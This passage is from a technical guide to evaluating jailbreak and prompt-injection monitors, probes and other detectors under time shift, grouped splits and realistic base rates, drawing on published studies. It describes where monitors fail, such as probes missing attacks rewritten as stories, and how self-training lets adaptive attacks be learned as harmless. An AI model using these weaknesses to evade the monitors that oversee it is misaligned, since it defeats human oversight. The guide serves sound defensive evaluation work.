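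The AUT does not show how performance changes over time. A monitor with a steady F1 of 0.725 could get the same AUT as one that improved from 0.50 to 0.90. The third detector in the study, a deep neural network, had an AUT of 0.64 over the two years, compared with DREBIN's 0.58, but DREBIN was better for the first few months. A company that retrained every quarter might reasonably have chosen DREBIN. Reports should therefore always include the monthly figures with the AUT.

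Retraining recovered much of the loss. Adding every new app to the training data each month raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68, but it required labels for 71,988 apps. Labelling only the 1% of apps with the least certain predictions, 709 in all, raised the scores to 0.71 and 0.46. The low figures in the table therefore apply to detectors that go two years without an update.

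In a longer version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the Android data to the end of 2018, for a total of 259,230 apps, and added case studies of malicious Windows programs and PDF files. They found less drift in the Windows and PDF data than in the Android data. How much a time split lowers the score depends on how fast the attacks change, so the drop for other detectors may be larger or smaller than the one from 0.91 to 0.58.

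### What the share of malware does to F1

Pendlebury and colleagues also changed the share of malware in the test set while keeping the time order realistic. They did this by removing harmless apps at random:

| Detector | Malware in training set | F1 with 10% malware in test | F1 with 90% malware in test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DREBIN | 10% | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 90% | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 0.32 | 0.33 |
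| MaMaDroid | 90% | 0.30 | 0.96 |

In each row the detector is the same in both tests, and F1 rises only because fewer harmless apps mean fewer false alarms.

The jump is large only for the detectors trained on 90% malware, which flag apps readily. DREBIN's two scores are roughly what a detector with a recall of 91% and a false positive rate of 24% would get. On 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, it would make 91 correct detections and 216 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.45. On 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, it would make 819 correct detections and 24 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.94. The detectors trained on 10% malware raise few false alarms. Most of their errors are missed malware, and removing harmless apps doesn't reduce those.

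MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from cross-validation on data with 86% malware. Pendlebury and colleagues got 0.97 when they repeated the cross-validation on data with 90% malware, but the same detector scored 0.32 in the realistic test after training on data with 10% malware. It fell from first of the three detectors on the published figures to last in the realistic test.

A rate of 10% is still far above most rates reported for chatbots and coding agents, and Kan and colleagues warn against treating it as a benchmark even for Android malware.

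### A false temporal split

In the third row of the time-order table, the malware and the harmless apps came from different years. A detector could therefore tell them apart by age, for example by checking whether an app used a recently introduced Android function. This mistake is easy to make because all the malware in the test set was newer than the malware in the training set, so the split appears to respect time order. With this split, DREBIN scored 0.77 instead of 0.58, and MaMaDroid scored 0.65 instead of 0.32.

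The same error is easy to make with safety datasets, because harmful and harmless prompts often come from separate collections. If a developer takes jailbreaks from a 2023 archive and harmless conversations from this year's traffic, the two sets will mention different chatbots and events. A monitor could score well on this data by learning which year a text comes from, but it would then miss this year's jailbreaks. A developer can check for this problem quickly by plotting the dates of harmful and harmless cases on the same chart before splitting the data.

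A dataset can also have "temporal" in its name without being ordered by date. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes an experiment with a "temporal corpus", in which real jailbreaks begin to appear at step 500 of a stream of prompts. The program doesn't read the prompts' timestamps, and the jailbreaks may be older than the classifier's training data. The paper acknowledges this. The experiment is a useful test of whether an alarm detects a sudden change in the stream, but it can't measure how a classifier's performance changes as its training data gets older.

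### Jailbreaks over ten months of 2023

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) is the closest equivalent of the malware study for language models. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. The benign queries came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from dated posts on forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the team relabelled these because many of the original labels were wrong.

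The other 3,000 are simulated using vote counts from JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. The Internet Archive had kept 188 snapshots of these counts. From 76 jailbreaks on the site, the team drew ten for each day. On average, half of the draws imitated novices, who pick a jailbreak in proportion to its net votes, and half imitated experienced users, who pick in proportion to how fast its votes are rising. For example, if jailbreak A has 90 votes and gains one a day, while B has 10 votes and gains four a day, a novice picks B 10% of the time and an experienced user picks it 80% of the time, so B makes up 45% of the draws on average. The team attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak drawn.

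A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, was fine-tuned on data from the first month and then left unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Over the whole period, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The team retrained a second version every week without new human labels. Each week the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the team added them to the training data as if those labels were correct. This version caught 99.7% of jailbreaks at the same false positive rate, as did one retrained on the true labels. In December, the last month, the fixed detector caught 94.5% and the self-trained one 99.7%, so that month's jailbreaks were still easy to catch for a detector with recent data, and the fixed detector's decline came from its age.

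Self-training works only if the detector already gets most of the new cases right, since any attack it misses goes into the next training set as harmless. A self-trained detector that started with one week of human labels instead of a month had 97.5% recall at a 1% false positive rate, slightly worse than the 98.0% of a detector that was never retrained. Self-training also lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6% for a design that takes less compute to train, with only a final layer trained on top of the language model. Retraining that design on true labels raised recall to 99.9%.

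The simulation probably makes the attacks easier to catch. It draws 3,000 times from 76 jailbreaks, so each appears about 40 times on average. After a jailbreak's first appearance, the detector mostly has to recognise a text it has already seen with a different request attached. People do reuse popular jailbreaks, so some repetition is realistic, but the recall figure doesn't measure how many new jailbreaks the detector catches on their first day. Meta released the base model, Llama 3.2, in 2024, so its training text could also have included discussions of the 2023 jailbreaks, which may have made them easier to detect.

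The false positive rate is also hard to measure precisely, because a rate of 0.1% means only about 20 false alarms among the 19,650 benign queries, or about two a month.

The largest gap is that Piet and colleagues don't test attackers who adapt to the detector. They assume that attackers don't know about it or don't try to get around it. The people who posted on JailbreakChat were trying to fool chatbots, and got no feedback from this detector. A determined attacker could rewrite a prompt until it passed, and a self-training system would then learn to treat that prompt as harmless. The team also tried two automated attack methods that weren't in the data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, the self-trained detector caught 10% for one method and 14% for the other. These attacks weren't aimed at the detector either, so the results don't show how well it would detect attacks designed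 to evade it.

### Drift in ordinary prompts

Harmless traffic changes too, and a monitor can start raising more false alarms without any new attacks. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided English-language WildChat prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 by date into 12 parts, which they call months. They compared earlier and later prompts using MAUVE, a score that is closer to 0 the more two sets of texts differ. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different times. Prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, differed more, with an average score of 0.05.

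They also compared language models trained on equal amounts of data, made up of prompts and answers. One model's data stopped at an earlier month, while the other's ran up to the later month used for testing. In one example, with another language model as the judge, a model trained up to month 3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7 data and tied 15%. The disadvantage generally grew with the time between training and test.

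The study measures how well models follow instructions, so its loss rates don't apply to safety classifiers. The MAUVE scores are more relevant, since a monitor reads the same kind of prompts. They suggest that a year of ordinary drift is a milder test than a launch in a new country, so a developer who plans to expand a service can't rely on a time split alone.

### When a time split is too mild or misleading

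If the same users, sources and attack templates appear on both sides of the cut-off, a time split may be barely harder than a random one. An audit of fake-news detectors found that holding out whole topics can be a harder test. The developer can make a time split more informative by reporting recall separately for attacks that first appeared after the cut-off. If the monitor catches 95% of all attacks but only 40% of new ones, its overall recall would fall if new attacks became a larger share of the total.

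Short datasets can also make a detector look better than it would be in deployment. Guerra and colleagues compared the learned systems with a simple baseline that flagged any program name or file location not seen in training. The baseline had the best F1 at the chosen thresholds on all four of their main datasets. Their captures cover days, so a new program in the test period has a fair chance of being part of an attack. Over months of normal use, people install many harmless new programs, so the baseline would probably raise far more false alarms.

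Data collected before a monitor was running can't show how attackers will react to it. Once the monitor starts blocking attacks, attackers have a reason to change their methods, and they may do so faster than they did in the historical data. A developer should treat the measured decline in performance as a forecast that assumes attackers behave as they did before, and add separate tests in which people or programs attack the monitor directly.

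A time split can also suggest the wrong cause for a change in performance. Between March and August, the developer may have rewritten the harm policy, hired new annotators, released a new chatbot and opened the service in another country. The monitor's recall on August's data reflects all of these changes. Some can be separated. Having the same annotators relabel a sample of March and August conversations under one policy removes changes in the labels. The developer should compare recall and the false positive rate before precision or F1, which also depend on the base rate. A different source of harmless prompts can raise the false positive rate even if nothing has changed over time. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on curated prompts and measured rates of 12% to 27% for one jailbreak detector on real users' prompts.

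Many chatbots receive the current date in their system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, and the date can influence the activations that a probe reads. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) describes probes on Llama-3.2-3B with a threshold set for 1% false positives under one date. When the researchers scored the same 2,556 prompts under 25 other dates, the probes still caught the jailbreaks, but false positives rose at the dates that affected the model most. A developer who compares months should therefore rerun a sample of old conversations with the new system prompt, including the new date. If the monitor flags more of them than before, at least part of the apparent drift comes from the developer's own system.

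## Holding out whole sources, tasks and attack families

A grouped split puts all examples that share a source, task, user or attack family in either the training set or the test set, which a split by date doesn't guarantee. If one forum supplied 300 of the developer's jailbreaks, the developer can train the monitor without them and then test it on all 300. The result measures how well the monitor handles a source absent from its training data.

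### What a random split leaks

The simplest form of leakage is a test example that exactly copies a training example. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a widely used collection of 44,898 real and fake news articles. With a random split, 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set, so a detector could classify them correctly by memorizing the training examples.

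Near-copies of test data in the training set are harder to notice. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out a smartphone's position in a mine from the local magnetic field. They cut each recording into windows of up to 700 measurements. When each window starts one measurement after the previous one, neighbouring windows of 700 measurements share 99.86% of their data, and a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set. A monitor that rescores an agent's whole run after every turn has the same problem, because each input contains nearly everything in the previous one.

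Prompts can also share a request or a template. Tehabsim and colleagues examined a released set of attack prompts that all made the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters at the end, so a detector could catch every one by recognising the request. The team built a replacement set that keeps the attack's template but uses 850 different requests.

Another weakness of safety data is that many datasets are wholly harmful or wholly harmless. Suppose a pool consists of 5,000 jailbreaks from one archive and 5,000 customer-service chats. A monitor that has learned only to tell the two sources apart will classify every test case correctly, so its cross-validation score will match that of a monitor that recognises jailbreaks.

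The news collection is an extreme case. Its real articles came from Reuters and its fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The two groups shared no subject labels, so a classifier given only the subject label had an F1 of 1.000.

A classifier can still rely on clues to a text's source after the obvious ones are removed. Verma deleted the subject labels, the agency's name and the duplicates, and the F1 of a simple word-based classifier fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. Even after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words, F1 was 0.926. The remaining clues were spread through each publisher's style, such as the way Reuters attributes quotations. A developer who can't remove all such clues has to test the detector on sources left out of its training data.

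### Building a grouped split

The developer first decides what counts as a group, such as a dataset, customer, task or attack template, and records each example's group.

The next step is to find near-duplicates. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) describe one way to do this in *Gate AI*, which evaluates a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker plants in material the model reads). They break each prompt into overlapping strings of five characters. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of strings they share divided by the number that occur in either. Prompts with a similarity of about 0.8 or more go into the same group, as do pieces cut from one long prompt. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into the same group.

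A prompt of 200 characters contains 196 overlapping five-character strings. Replacing one six-letter word with another changes ten of them, so the two versions share 186 of the 206 distinct strings they contain. Their similarity is 0.90, and the method groups them. But two prompts that use the same 200-character jailbreak template, each followed by a different 100-character request, share only about 196 of 396 strings. Their similarity is 0.49, and the method keeps them apart. Text matching alone misses many shared templates, so the developer has to record the template separately.

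When a developer holds out whole datasets, the same prompt may still appear in both a training dataset and a test dataset. The developer should delete the training copy.

The developer then holds out each group in turn, trains on the rest and tests on the held-out group. The validation data for choosing the threshold should come from yet another group, so that the threshold is also tested on an unfamiliar source. The pooled result mostly reflects the largest groups, so the report should also give the recall for each group of attacks, the false positive rate for each group of harmless cases, and the number of cases in each group.

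Running a random split with the same model and settings also helps. Goehausen and Sousa treat the difference in F1 between the random and grouped splits as an estimate of how much leakage inflates the score. In an earlier version, the share of attacks varied between the grouped folds, which also affected the difference, so they now keep that share nearly constant. Their groups contain only near-copies and pieces of the same prompt, so most datasets still appear on both sides of the split. They hold out whole datasets in a separate test, where the score on one benchmark with an unusual role-playing format was far below the average.

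One of their other checks can't detect a leak. They shuffle the true labels, score the detector's existing predictions against the shuffled labels, and take a chance-level score as evidence that nothing leaked. But a detector that had memorised every test answer would also score at chance on this check.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, reports the most detailed test of this kind for attack detectors. The test uses 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with harmless material such as office emails. Fomin merged two password datasets that used the same set-up, which left 17 datasets to hold out. Six contain only malicious prompts,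 five contain only harmless ones and six contain both.

The main detector is a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's last-layer activations at the end of the user's message. Its AUROC was 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets for six of the datasets. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and pooled the scores, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The chance that a random malicious prompt scores below a random harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%.

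Probes on three other models also did worse on held-out datasets:

| Model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, dataset held out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The rounded scores for the smallest model actually differ by 16.9 points, slightly more than the reported gap.

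Results for single datasets varied much more. On one mixed dataset, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included the same source and 69.1% when they didn't. On another, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in the output of an agent's tools, but only 42.8% of the direct requests in HarmBench. The probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. A good result on one held-out dataset is therefore weak evidence of how a probe will perform on a different dataset, or how a probe on another model will perform on the same one.

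Part of the loss in accuracy comes from Fomin's fixed threshold of 0.5, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets. The probes also ranked prompts less well, with AUROCs from 0.655 to 0.994 within the mixed datasets. The pooled AUROC is harder to interpret because it compares scores from 17 separately trained probes and also depends on how much the datasets differ in difficulty.

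The reported 95% confidence interval for the pooled figure, 0.911 to 0.915, is far too narrow as a guide to performance on a new source, because it reflects uncertainty from the choice of prompts but not of datasets. The 17 held-out accuracies average 80.6%, with a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the datasets were a random sample of possible sources, the 95% interval for that average would be roughly 72% to 89%.

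The probe also did poorly at low false positive rates. At a threshold that flagged 0.4% of the prompts in the harmless datasets, it caught 46% of direct harmful requests, 20% of jailbreaks and about 12% of password attacks.

### Can the detector recognise the dataset?

To test whether the main probe could use a prompt's dataset as a shortcut, Fomin trained a second classifier to identify that dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the main probe, compared with about 6% for guessing. It was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a much longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

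These figures don't measure how much the attack detector relies on the shortcut, because office emails and password attacks are easy to tell apart for legitimate reasons. A more direct experiment removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02. Detection of injections in one email dataset rose by 21 points, but detection of InjecAgent attacks fell by 34. Some of the information that identifies the dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so a developer can't simply delete it.

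Fomin also looked at the 50 autoencoder features with the most influence on the detector. On Llama, 14 of them lost at least half their weight when some dataset was left out of training, and on Gemma 22 did. The Llama count ranges from 7 to 28 depending on the cut-off for a lost weight. Removing the 14 features changed AUROC by only 0.1 points, so the paper doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

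Seven remedies made little difference to accuracy on held-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---:|
| Training the detector so that a second model can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving prompts from large datasets less weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
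| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Removing the 22 unstable features (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The +0.4 was also unstable between training runs. Fomin tuned these methods only moderately, so better versions may exist. All seven methods rearrange or reweight the same training data without adding examples that resemble the held-out dataset.

A duplicate check found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, were exact copies of prompts in another dataset. When one harmless dataset is held out, copies of its prompts remain in the training data, so holding it out doesn't eliminate this leak, contrary to what the paper argues. The held-out results for harmless prompts are probably a little too good, and the true gap may be wider.

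### Is a whole dataset too much to hold out?

A held-out dataset can differ more from a detector's training data than any input the detector would receive in use. The Llama probe wrongly flagged 17.4% of office emails when it had trained on no emails from that archive. A developer whose assistant reads email would have ordinary emails to train on, so this figure would poorly predict the assistant's false positive rate. The definition of an attack also varies between datasets. One may include any harmful request and another only attempts to override instructions, so a detector trained on one definition will seem to fail when tested under the other.

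Holding out one dataset can also make the test too easy if a similar dataset stays in training. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain direct harmful requests, so when Fomin held out one, the detector still learned from the other. Holding out both together lowered accuracy on them from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in documents or tool output, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about one point more than holding out single datasets did. None of these tests includes an attacker who studies the detector and adapts.

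Holding out a whole dataset estimates how well the detector would do on an unfamiliar source, but such sources may be a small part of the traffic it handles. For an established service, a reasonable compromise is to hold out whole sources of attacks but split the harmless traffic by user and date, because the developer will always have some of that traffic to train on. For a new product, where the developer has no such traffic, it is fairer to hold out the harmless sources as well.

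### A random split can choose the wrong model

A random split can mislead developers about which detector is best, because it can inflate some detectors' scores more than others. Verma's audit gives an example, comparing a linear word-based classifier with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, on the same articles. With a random split, DistilBERT scored higher, with an F1 of 0.9993 against 0.9905.

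Verma then trained both DistilBERT and the linear classifier on articles about some subjects, mostly American politics, and tested them on others, including world news. DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects but 0.2592 on the test articles. The linear classifier had a test F1 of 0.8067. DistilBERT's test F1 averaged 0.2575 over five runs, so its low score was not due to one unusual training run.

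Part of the drop came from the lower share of fake articles, which was 11.9% in this test set and 46.1% in the random split. DistilBERT caught 99.9% of the fake articles, but the published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 77% of the real ones. When Verma removed real articles until 46.1% were fake again, F1 rose to 0.689 for DistilBERT and 0.943 for the linear classifier. The change of subject therefore lowered DistilBERT's F1 from 0.999 to 0.689, and the lower base rate lowered it further to 0.259. With 11.9% of articles fake, the best possible threshold would have given an F1 of 0.802, but a developer would have needed labelled articles on the new subjects to find it.

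The validation set did not reveal the problem because it came from the same subjects as the training data. Splitting by date did not reveal it either, as DistilBERT's F1 was 0.9922 on later articles, probably because each publisher's style hardly changed over the period. Detectors trained on the whole collection did little better than guessing when Verma tested them on short political claims from another source, with AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.57. Those claims averaged 18 words, compared with about 415 for the articles, so the difference in length may explain some of this failure.

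In the smartphone study, Platte and colleagues trained 112 model configurations with each of three data splits. They calculated precision for each location and then averaged it over the locations. The median was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 when the test phone was absent from training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new.

The rank correlation between the random split and the test with a new phone was 0.33, and for a new person it was 0.30. A value of 1 would mean the models ranked in the same order in both tests, and 0 would mean the orders were unrelated. These weak correlations were due to 16 configurations that used only the strength of the magnetic field and failed in all three tests. Among the other 96, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.11. Among the 83 that scored above 0.95 in the random split, they were −0.56 and −0.65, so models with higher random-split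 scores in this group tended to do worse with a new phone or person. Rankings in the new-phone and new-person tests were similar, with a correlation of 0.89.

One reason is that some models also used the angle at which the phone was held. In a second mine, including the angle raised precision slightly in the random split but lowered it by about 0.2 with a new phone, presumably because the angle helped the models recognise particular recordings. These effect sizes are specific to magnetic sensors and won't carry over to text. The news audit found the same kind of reversal in text, though with only two models.

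### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Training and test data can differ in a property of the prompt, such as its length. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that a Google DeepMind team built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because training on long ones took much more computing. It then tested the probes on long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to a request. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

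| Probe | Long prompts in training | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | No | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | No | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention | Yes | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention, highest token score only | No | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention, highest ten-token average | No | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

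An attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average of their scores. It missed about 10% of attacks in short prompts, much like the other designs, but 88% in long prompts. A test set of only short prompts would not have revealed this failure. Even with weighting, the surrounding code in a long prompt can outweigh the request. Using only the highest token score caught every long attack but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, because a few tokens will score high by chance when there are so many.

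Kramár and colleagues found two solutions. Adding long prompts to the training data cut the misses to 1.34% but made training 22 times as expensive. Averaging over ten tokens at a time and taking the highest average worked nearly as well without any long training prompts. The team preferred the second design partly because of its test results, so those results may slightly overstate how well it works.

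Even with the length problem solved, the preferred probe missed 42% of held-out attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories. It missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with a list of existing jailbreaks, which it also hadn't trained on. A pooled miss rate would have hidden this difference.

The harmless prompts were also split by source, with training traffic from one Google product and validation and test traffic from another. The validation set contained no coding requests, while the test set contained only coding requests. This tested the threshold under a change of both task and product, as might happen after a launch.

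### Matching the groups to the expected novelty

The right group depends on what will be new when the monitor is in use:

| What will be new | What to hold out together |
|---|---|
| Harmful requests in a familiar template | All prompts that make the same request |
| Attack templates | All prompts built from the same template or close variants |
| Customers or tasks | All cases from that customer or task, harmful and harmless |
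| Users | Everything from the same account |
| Much longer inputs | All inputs above a chosen length |

Attacks will often combine a new jailbreak template with a new harmful request. If a developer holds out a template but the same requests appear in training under other templates, the monitor may recognise the requests. To test new templates with new requests, the developer has to exclude from training every prompt that shares a template or a request with the test set. Suppose the data cover ten templates and ten equal batches of requests, in every combination. Holding out one template and one batch leaves 1% of the prompts for testing, 81% for training and 18% unused. Rotating through all 100 combinations uses every prompt for testing once, but requires training 100 monitors.

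Researchers have chosen datasets to test prompt-injection detectors on particular changes in input. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses one dataset of instructions hidden in documents and another of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses two injection tests, only one of which includes such harmless prompts. If a detector fails only on that test, the developer knows to look at its false alarms before collecting more attacks.

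The developer can check the choice of held-out groups against a sample of unlabelled deployment traffic. One classifier is trained to separate the training data from the deployment sample, and another to separate the training data from a held-out group. If the deployment sample is much harder to separate, the held-out group probably differs from the training data more than real traffic does. If it is much easier, the test may be too easy. The comparison is rough, because a new greeting at the top of every conversation would make the traffic easy to recognise without making attacks harder to detect.

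Attacks are too rare for a small sample of traffic to reveal much about them. The developer can instead go through past incidents and count how many used a template, request or source that was absent from the training data at the time. If most did, the developer should use the results on held-out attack families to judge whether the monitor is good enough. If nearly all were variants of known attacks, a split that holds out only near-duplicates and requests is closer to deployment conditions.

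## Matching the test set to the deployment base rate

Even when a developer carefully splits a test set by date and source, half of its conversations may be harmful, compared with one in a thousand in real traffic. The monitor's recall and false positive rate will be the same in real traffic as long as the harmful and harmless conversations there are each similar to those in the test set. Its precision, accuracy and F1 also depend on the share of conversations that are harmful, so the developer has to recalculate them for the real traffic.

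### Precision at a given base rate

Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. A share *b* of the traffic is harmful and the monitor flags a fraction *t* of it, so true alarms make up *bt* of all conversations. The other 1 − *b* is harmless and the monitor flags a fraction *f* of it, so false alarms make up (1 − *b*)*f*. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms:

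precision = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

For the example monitor, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the formula gives:

| Base rate | True alarms per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

The first row is the balanced test. With the same monitor at a base rate of 0.1%, reviewers read about eleven false alarms for every true one.

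Dividing the true alarms by the false ones gives a version that is easier to use in one's head:

true alarms / false alarms = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × (*t* / *f*).

The example monitor has *t* / *f* = 90, so an alarm multiplies the odds that a conversation is harmful by 90. At a base rate of 0.1%, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 90 to 999, which is a precision of 8.3%. Better recall would help little, since catching every harmful conversation would raise precision only to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% at the same recall would raise precision to 47.4%. For more than half of the alarms to be true, the false positive rate has to be below about 0.09%.

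F1 falls from 0.942 in the balanced test to 0.15 at a base rate of 0.1%. Accuracy rises from 94.5% to 99.0%, because nearly all the traffic is harmless and the monitor classifies 99% of that traffic correctly. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9% at that base rate.

### The base-rate argument in intrusion detection

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) makes this argument about programs that search computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging what a positive result means without considering how rare the condition is.

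Axelsson imagined a site with a couple of dozen users whose computers produce a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in about ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million, or 0.002%. A detector that catches all 20 records needs a false positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If its recall drops to 70%, its precision at the same false positive rate is still 58%. The false positive rate therefore limits such a detector's performance much more than recall does.

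If the records are grouped into 100,000 events a day, with ten records in each, a false positive rate of 0.1% gives about 100 false alarms a day and a precision of at most 2%. One security officer might manage to read them all, but Axelsson argued that the officer would soon stop trying, because people learn to ignore alarms that are mostly false. The evidence came from operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, since nobody had run such experiments with security staff. Axelsson also had to assume the number of break-ins. A developer with better figures can put them into the same formula, and the conclusion will be similar for most of the rates that AI developers have reported.

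The same paper calculates how often a detector is right when it raises no alarm, which is close to 100% of the time for almost any detector. At a base rate of 0.1%, the example monitor leaves 989,110 conversations in a million unflagged, and 100 of them are harmful. This means 99.99% of unflagged conversations are harmless, but 99.9% of all conversations were harmless to begin with. A developer who advertises the 99.99% figure therefore gives hardly any evidence that the monitor works.

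Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, apply the calculation to defences against callers who use AI to imitate someone's face or voice. They replace recall with the attack prevention rate, the share of attacks in which the victim doesn't do what the attacker wants. They replace the false positive rate with the benign pass-through rate, the share of legitimate calls that go ahead without unnecessary interference. Their hypothetical defence prevents 90% of attacks and lets 99% of legitimate calls through. Its precision is 47.6%, 8.3% or 0.9% at base rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. These figures match the example monitor's because the underlying rates are the same.

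A stronger defence lets 99.9% of legitimate calls through. At a base rate of 0.1% its precision is 47.4%, so a tenfold cut in the false-alarm rate almost exactly offsets a tenfold drop in the base rate. A given detector's AUROC would be the same at every base rate, so a buyer can't use it to tell how precision changes as attacks become rarer.

The calculation assumes that the defence intervened once in every prevented attack and never in a successful one. Real victims ignore some correct warnings, so a real defence's prevention rate could be lower than its recall.

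Ho and colleagues recommend reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates, and separately for types of request that differ in how often they are fraudulent. They also suggest checking only high-value decisions. Suppose 10% of calls ask for a money transfer, and these include 80% of the attacks. The base rate among these calls is then 0.8% instead of 0.1%, and a detector with the example monitor's detection and false positive rates has a precision of 42% on them. However, the other 20% of attacks go unchecked.

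### Discarding cases or reweighting them

Suppose the developer has 1,000 harmful test conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, and wants results for a base rate of 0.1%. The developer can discard harmful conversations at random until ten remain. The test set then has the right proportions, and the developer can calculate precision and F1 directly.

Removing harmful cases to match the deployment base rate discards almost all the evidence about recall. The standard error of a measured recall is the square root of *t*(1 − *t*) / *n*, where *t* is the true recall and *n* is the number of harmful cases in the test set. With a true recall of 90% and ten harmful cases, the standard error is about 9.5 percentage points. The monitor has a 35% chance of catching all ten and appearing perfect, and a 7% chance of catching seven or fewer.

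It is better to keep all 1,000 harmful conversations and give each test case a weight. To represent a million conversations at a base rate of 0.1%, the developer gives each harmful case a weight of 1 (1,000 / 1,000) and each harmless case a weight of 99.9 (999,000 / 10,000). If the monitor flags 900 of the harmful cases and 100 of the harmless ones, the weighted counts are 900 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. Precision is 8.3%, as in the formula. The standard error of recall is about 0.95 points, a tenth of what it was. The developer can also change the weights to see results at any other base rate without drawing a new test set.

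Reweighting magnifies errors in the estimated false positive rate, though. In the original test, with only 1,000 harmless conversations, each would count as 999. The monitor flagged ten, which is compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 1.8%. Precision at a base rate of 0.1% could then be between 5% and 16%. Extra harmless cases are therefore useful even when the developer already has equal numbers of harmless and harmful ones.

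Weights can correct only the proportions. A developer still needs a random sample of real traffic to estimate the base rate and to see what harmless traffic looks like, including the half-finished and confusing messages that a curated collection leaves out. Realistic traffic is also needed to test systems whose decision on one case depends on the others in the stream. For example, if a monitor sends the hundred most suspicious conversations of each day to reviewers, whether it sends a particular conversation depends on all the others from that day.

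A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain about ten harmful ones, too few to measure recall. It makes sense to use the random sample for the false positive rate and the larger collection of harmful cases for recall. The developer can also read the ten or so harmful conversations in the sample and check whether the collection contains similar ones.

### Rescaling scores for a new base rate

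A changed base rate also affects what a score means. Half of the monitor's training conversations were harmful. Suppose that 95% of the training conversations it scored at 0.95 were harmful. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful in use, a much smaller share of the conversations with that score should be harmful.

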